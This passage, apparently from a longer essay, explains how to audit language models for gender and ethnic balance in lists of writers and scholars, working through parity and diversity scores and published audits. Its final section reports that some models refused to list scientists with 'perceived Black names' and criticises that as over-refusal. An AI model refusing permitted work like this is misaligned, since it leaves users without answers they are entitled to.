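An auditor first chooses a fixed set of requests. It should include both the open question about great writers and some closed questions, such as which Americans have won the Nobel Prize in Literature. If a developer has adjusted the model to give more varied lists, the closed questions will show whether the adjustment also affects answers that should never vary, as happened with Gemini's pictures. The auditor also records the model's version, the date, the system prompt and whether the model can search the web, since changing any of these can change the names the model gives.

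The next step is to vary the wording without changing the meaning, for example with "List ten great American authors" or "Who are ten great American writers?" Replacing "great" with "famous" creates a different request, so those answers need their own scores. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues varied seven features of their prompt and tried every combination. They told the model that it was either a recruiter or a PhD student seeking an adviser, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. They asked in English, German or Spanish for one, five or ten professors, either junior or senior, in one of two subfields of each discipline. This gave

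2 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 2,160 prompts

They gave each prompt to every model ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries, and 86% of the answers were usable lists. They tried every combination of language and country, so they could separate the effects of the two.

Auditors need to repeat each request because models generate words partly at random. If a model includes Zora Neale Hurston in a quarter of its answers, she will be missing from all ten of ten attempts about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). Each attempt should be a new conversation so earlier lists can't influence later ones. For the request about American writers, five wordings with twenty attempts each would give a hundred lists. Since most names would recur, one person could check them all by hand.

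Repeating a request also shows how stable the answers are. Espín-Noboa and Méndez sent most of their requests twice a day for 31 days and compared each list with the previous one. Their consistency score is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them, so two lists of ten that share seven names score 7/13, or 0.54. A low score is a fault if the developer wants everyone to get the same answer, but not if the developer rotates some of the names on purpose.

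The auditor then checks that the people are real and fit the request, which is called factuality in the scholar audits. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues compared names with 6.7 million scholars in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and with a second database, OpenAlex. They also checked the field, career stage and country of each real scholar they matched. An audit of the writers request would check that each person is real, American and a writer, and that any books in the answer are theirs. It would need a rule for borderline cases such as Henry James, who became a British subject, and Vladimir Nabokov, who wrote his early novels in Russian.

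Finally, the auditor labels each person's groups, chooses one or more reference distributions and calculates the scores. It's best to choose the references before looking at any answers. Otherwise an auditor can pick the reference that gives the result they want.

### Scoring one list by hand

Parity measures how closely a list matches a reference. Espín-Noboa and Méndez define it as

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

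where p is a group's share of the list, q is its share of the reference, and the sum covers all the groups. The sum counts each mismatch twice, because a surplus in one group is a shortage in another, so the formula halves it. With only two groups, parity is 1 minus the gap in women's share. A list of ten with two women therefore gets three different scores against three of the references discussed earlier:

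- Nineteenth-century books (10% women): 1 − |0.20 − 0.10| = 0.90
- The 2022 Norton anthology (36% women): 1 − |0.20 − 0.36| = 0.84
- The population (50% women): 1 − |0.20 − 0.50| = 0.70

Diversity measures how evenly a list is spread across groups, without any outside reference. The usual formula is Shannon entropy, divided by its maximum so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

diversity = −Σ p log p / log(number of groups)

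For a list of two women and eight men, the score is −(0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8) / log 2 ≈ 0.72. The next table gives the scores for other lists of ten.

| Women in ten | Parity with 10% | Parity with 36% | Parity with 50% | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
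| 5 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a developer changes the model so that its usual list has three women instead of one. The list gets worse when compared with nineteenth-century books, as its parity score falls from 1.00 to 0.80, but much better when compared with the Norton, as the score rises from 0.74 to 0.94. Both results are correct, so a parity score is meaningless without its reference.

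The table also shows that parity can hide the direction of a mismatch. Against the 10% reference, a list with no women scores the same as a list with two. Diversity has a similar problem, since eight women and two men score 0.72, the same as two women and eight men. It also has a built-in target of equal groups, because only they can score 1. An audit should therefore publish the counts next to the scores.

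The auditor should score each list separately and then score all the names together, because balance within answers differs from balance across users. The model imagined earlier gives ten men to 64% of users and ten women to the rest. Its pooled names score a perfect 1.00 for parity with the Norton's 36% women, but its individual lists average only 0.54.

### Longer lists and stated locations

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues measured diversity by gender, ethnicity, country, number of publications and number of citations. They measured parity for all of these except country, using the scholars in their database as the reference. They also introduced a popularity score, the share of recommended scholars in the most published or most cited third of the database.

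The number of names requested had a large effect on several scores. These are averages across all the models:

| Names requested | Real scholars | Right field, among real scholars | Gender parity | Citation parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Parity was bound to rise with longer lists, as Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, because one person belongs to one group and can't reproduce the mix of a population. Of the scholars in the database whose gender is known, 32.5% are women. Lists drawn at random from such a population would have an average gender parity of 0.56 with one name, 0.82 with five and 0.88 with ten. So the models' increase from 0.57 to 0.77 isn't evidence that they choose more fairly when they give more names. If anything, they fell further behind random draws. Auditors should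 compare parity only between lists of the same length.

Longer lists contained a slightly higher share of real people, but fewer of those people worked in the requested field. The field score of 0.99 for single names is suspiciously high. Single names also scored 0.99 for career stage and 1.00 for country, although the country was right only 45% of the time overall when the prompt mentioned Ecuador. Lists without any correct match may have dropped out of the averages, which would leave only perfect scores among lists of one. The drop from 0.63 to 0.50 between five names and ten would be less affected by this. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for the top 100 physicists instead of the top five, the share of real physicists fell from 95% to 86%, and repeated names rose from none to 18% of the list.

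The country in the prompt affected the choice of people far more than the language or the role did. It accounted for 31% of the variation in geographic diversity and 24% in ethnic diversity, while language and role accounted for almost none of the variation in any score. Ethnic diversity was 0.02 with Japan in the prompt, compared with 0.26 for Germany and 0.32 for Canada. Half of the scholars recommended for Japan were in the most published third, but only 19% of those recommended for Ecuador were. The models also named real scholars more often for some countries than for others, with 84% real for Japan and 57% for South Africa.

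These differences aren't all bias. A recruiter in Japan may well want people who already work there, and 92% of the real scholars recommended for Japan did. However, the prompts never specified local scholars, so that preference was an assumption. The same assumption would be wrong for the writers request, since the user's location doesn't change who the great American writers are. An auditor could test for this error by adding "I live in Osaka" to that request and counting how many names change.

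These scores only count groups, so people who ask in German and English may still see different names despite the tiny effect of language. Goethals and Rhue found that language did affect the lower-ranked names, but many of the ten languages they used are less alike than English, German and Spanish.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues added up the four parity scores, and no model came near the maximum of 4. The models that did well on both accuracy and parity reached only 2.2 to 2.4. A score of 4 was impossible on this test because a third of the prompts asked for a single name, and one name can match at most a third of a population split into low, medium and high citation groups. With ideal choices, the average parity score over lists of one, five and ten names would have been about 0.71 for citations and the same for publications.

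Full parity on citations would also be a strange goal. The model was asked for scholars with impactful research, but a list that matched the whole database would take a third of its names from the least cited third. Matching the population is easier to defend for gender and ethnicity, because the user didn't ask the model to judge those.

Switching models mostly improved the form of the answers. The choice of model explained 41% of the variation in whether an answer was usable, but at most 7% of the variation in any parity score. A developer who wants different people on the list will probably have to change the instructions or the training.

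### Trying to improve accuracy and balance together

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested three changes that a user or developer can make without retraining a model. They checked the names against the authors in American Physical Society journals, a record that goes back to 1893.

The simplest change tested was to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Higher temperatures produced fewer usable lists and less overlap between lists, but the mix of genders and ethnicities barely changed. The models were mostly replacing people with others from the same groups. A developer who wants to rotate names should draw them from a chosen pool rather than rely on temperature.

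Explicit instructions had more effect. The two researchers requested lists of 100 physicists, asking for a balance of genders in some requests and only women or only men in others. Asking for balance made the lists more diverse by gender but lowered the share of real physicists. It changed gender parity little, probably because the reference is mostly men, so an evenly split list has a larger share of women than the reference. Requests for only women produced the most errors, while requests for only men stayed accurate.

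With web search switched on, two Gemini 2.5 models were about as accurate as before or slightly more so, but their lists became less diverse. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that web pages favour senior researchers and those in rich countries. Combining search with requests for diversity improved balance less than the requests alone did, and made the answers less accurate.

None of the three changes improved both accuracy and parity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez think this conflict is structural, at least in their tests, and that resolving it will require changing the models themselves, such as by adding structured knowledge about scholars.

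That conclusion is too pessimistic for a short list of writers. A model asked for 100 women in physics soon runs out of famous ones and starts to guess. A list of ten American writers needs only three or four women, and any recent model knows dozens. Some of the apparent errors may have been real physicists who had published elsewhere. In the larger audit of 43 models, those with better parity did not tend to be less accurate. The correlation was 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance, and several models scored above the median on both measures.

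### Errors in labels and references

The scholar audits infer gender and ethnicity from names, which is the only practical method for millions of people. It works badly for ethnicity. Two people working with Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues labelled the same 100 names and agreed on only 64. In 14 cases, one chose White and the other Black. A program could not infer from their names that Ralph Ellison and Richard Wright were Black, so it could easily count no Black writers in a list that had several.

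Biographies are a better source for writers. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) took race and gender from Wikidata, a public database, where it had an entry for the author. For everyone else, they asked two models and kept only the authors on whom both agreed. A hand check of 200 authors found errors for 1%. However, leaving out the authors on whom the models disagreed removes the hardest cases from the audit. Jean Toomer, who wrote *Cane*, objected to being classed as a Negro writer, and no database can settle how to count him. An auditor should publish such decisions so that others can recalculate the scores.

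Missing labels can distort the reference as well as the list. In Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' database, 28% of physicists have no gender label, compared with 6% of sociologists. Women are 24% of the labeled physicists, but their share of all physicists could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unlabeled physicists are men, to 45%, if they are all women. A list with two women in ten has a parity of 0.97 measured against the low figure and 0.75 against the high one, so the missing labels matter more here than most differences between models.

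Matching names with a database can also overstate or understate accuracy. Espín-Noboa and Méndez counted a name as real if anyone in the database had it, so an invented physicist with a common name could pass. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' program seems to have judged fields too strictly. When people checked 38 recommendations by hand, the program had recognised only half of the correct fields. That sample contained very few correct fields, so the figure is rough, but the true accuracy about fields is probably higher than the published scores.

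Even with perfect labels, the reference can have the skew that an audit is meant to detect. Physics has long been mostly male, so a model that copies its past membership gets a high parity score. Citations also reinforce themselves, as Barolo told Computer Weekly, and Smith made a similar argument about classics. An audit of writers that used the number of scholarly articles as its only reference would give a model a higher score for repeating critics' past choices. The auditor should report parity against at least two references, such as the 2022 Norton and the population.

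### Separating what a model knows from what it mentions

A model may leave a writer off a list because it has learned little about the writer's work, or because it has learned about the work but doesn't mention it. Berman and colleagues used quotations to test both possibilities in 11 models. They matched authors from different groups by the number of Google results for their names, so that differences in fame would not explain the findings.

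Berman and colleagues asked language models who had written a series of quotations. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right about a quarter of the time, and their accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women. The researchers then asked for the context of each quotation without mentioning the author. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. Averaged over all the models, the gap between these two groups was 15 points. In one example, GPT-5.1 identified Alice Walker as the author of a quotation when asked directly but didn't name her when asked about the context.

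The gap shrank to about four points when the prompt included the correct author, and for GPT-5.1 it almost disappeared. So much of the gap seems to come from what the models know or can recall. Google results are an imperfect control, though, because a person can be famous for something other than writing, and one author's lines may be quoted far more often than another's.

An audit of lists can make the same distinction by asking the model about the missing writers. If a model never includes Nella Larsen, the auditor can ask which novels she wrote and what critics admire in them. If the answers are good, an instruction to consider a wider range of writers may be enough to add her. If the answers confuse *Passing* with another novel, requiring her on the list would add false statements about her, and the developer needs to make the model more accurate about her work first. Toro Isaza and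 Kopp made a similar check when they asked models for authors' gender, race and nationality, but correct answers to those questions don't show that a model can describe the books accurately.

### Asking for a different basis

A default answer is easier to accept if users can change it, so an audit should include a follow-up request. After the model lists ten writers, the auditor might ask for poets only. Walt Whitman and Emily Dickinson should stay from the recommended list, and most of the others should go, though Herman Melville could also stay because he published several books of verse. The score is the share of names on the new list that meet the new criterion. A model that keeps Hawthorne and describes him as a poet fails, even if it agreed to the change.

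For comparison, the auditor should also follow up in some conversations by asking for the list again without giving a new criterion. If three names usually change anyway, three new names after a request for "more influential" writers don't show that the model understood the request.

The scholar audits suggest that models follow some changes of basis much better than others. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked for senior physicists, 80% of the real people listed had careers of the right length, compared with only 15% when they asked for early-career physicists. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 93% for senior professors and 57% for junior ones. Models seem to fall back on established names even when a user asks for newer ones. A similar test for writers would ask for ten great American writers who published their first book after 2010, which anyone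 can check against publication dates.

Refusing a reasonable request also counts as a failure. Some models in Espín-Noboa and Méndez's audit declined to list scientists with "perceived Black names", calling the request discriminatory. That objection has some merit, because guessing race from names is a poor method. But any librarian would answer a request for ten Black American novelists. The auditor should ask for women and for men, for neglected writers and for the traditional canon, and compare how often the model complies and how many of the names fit the request.
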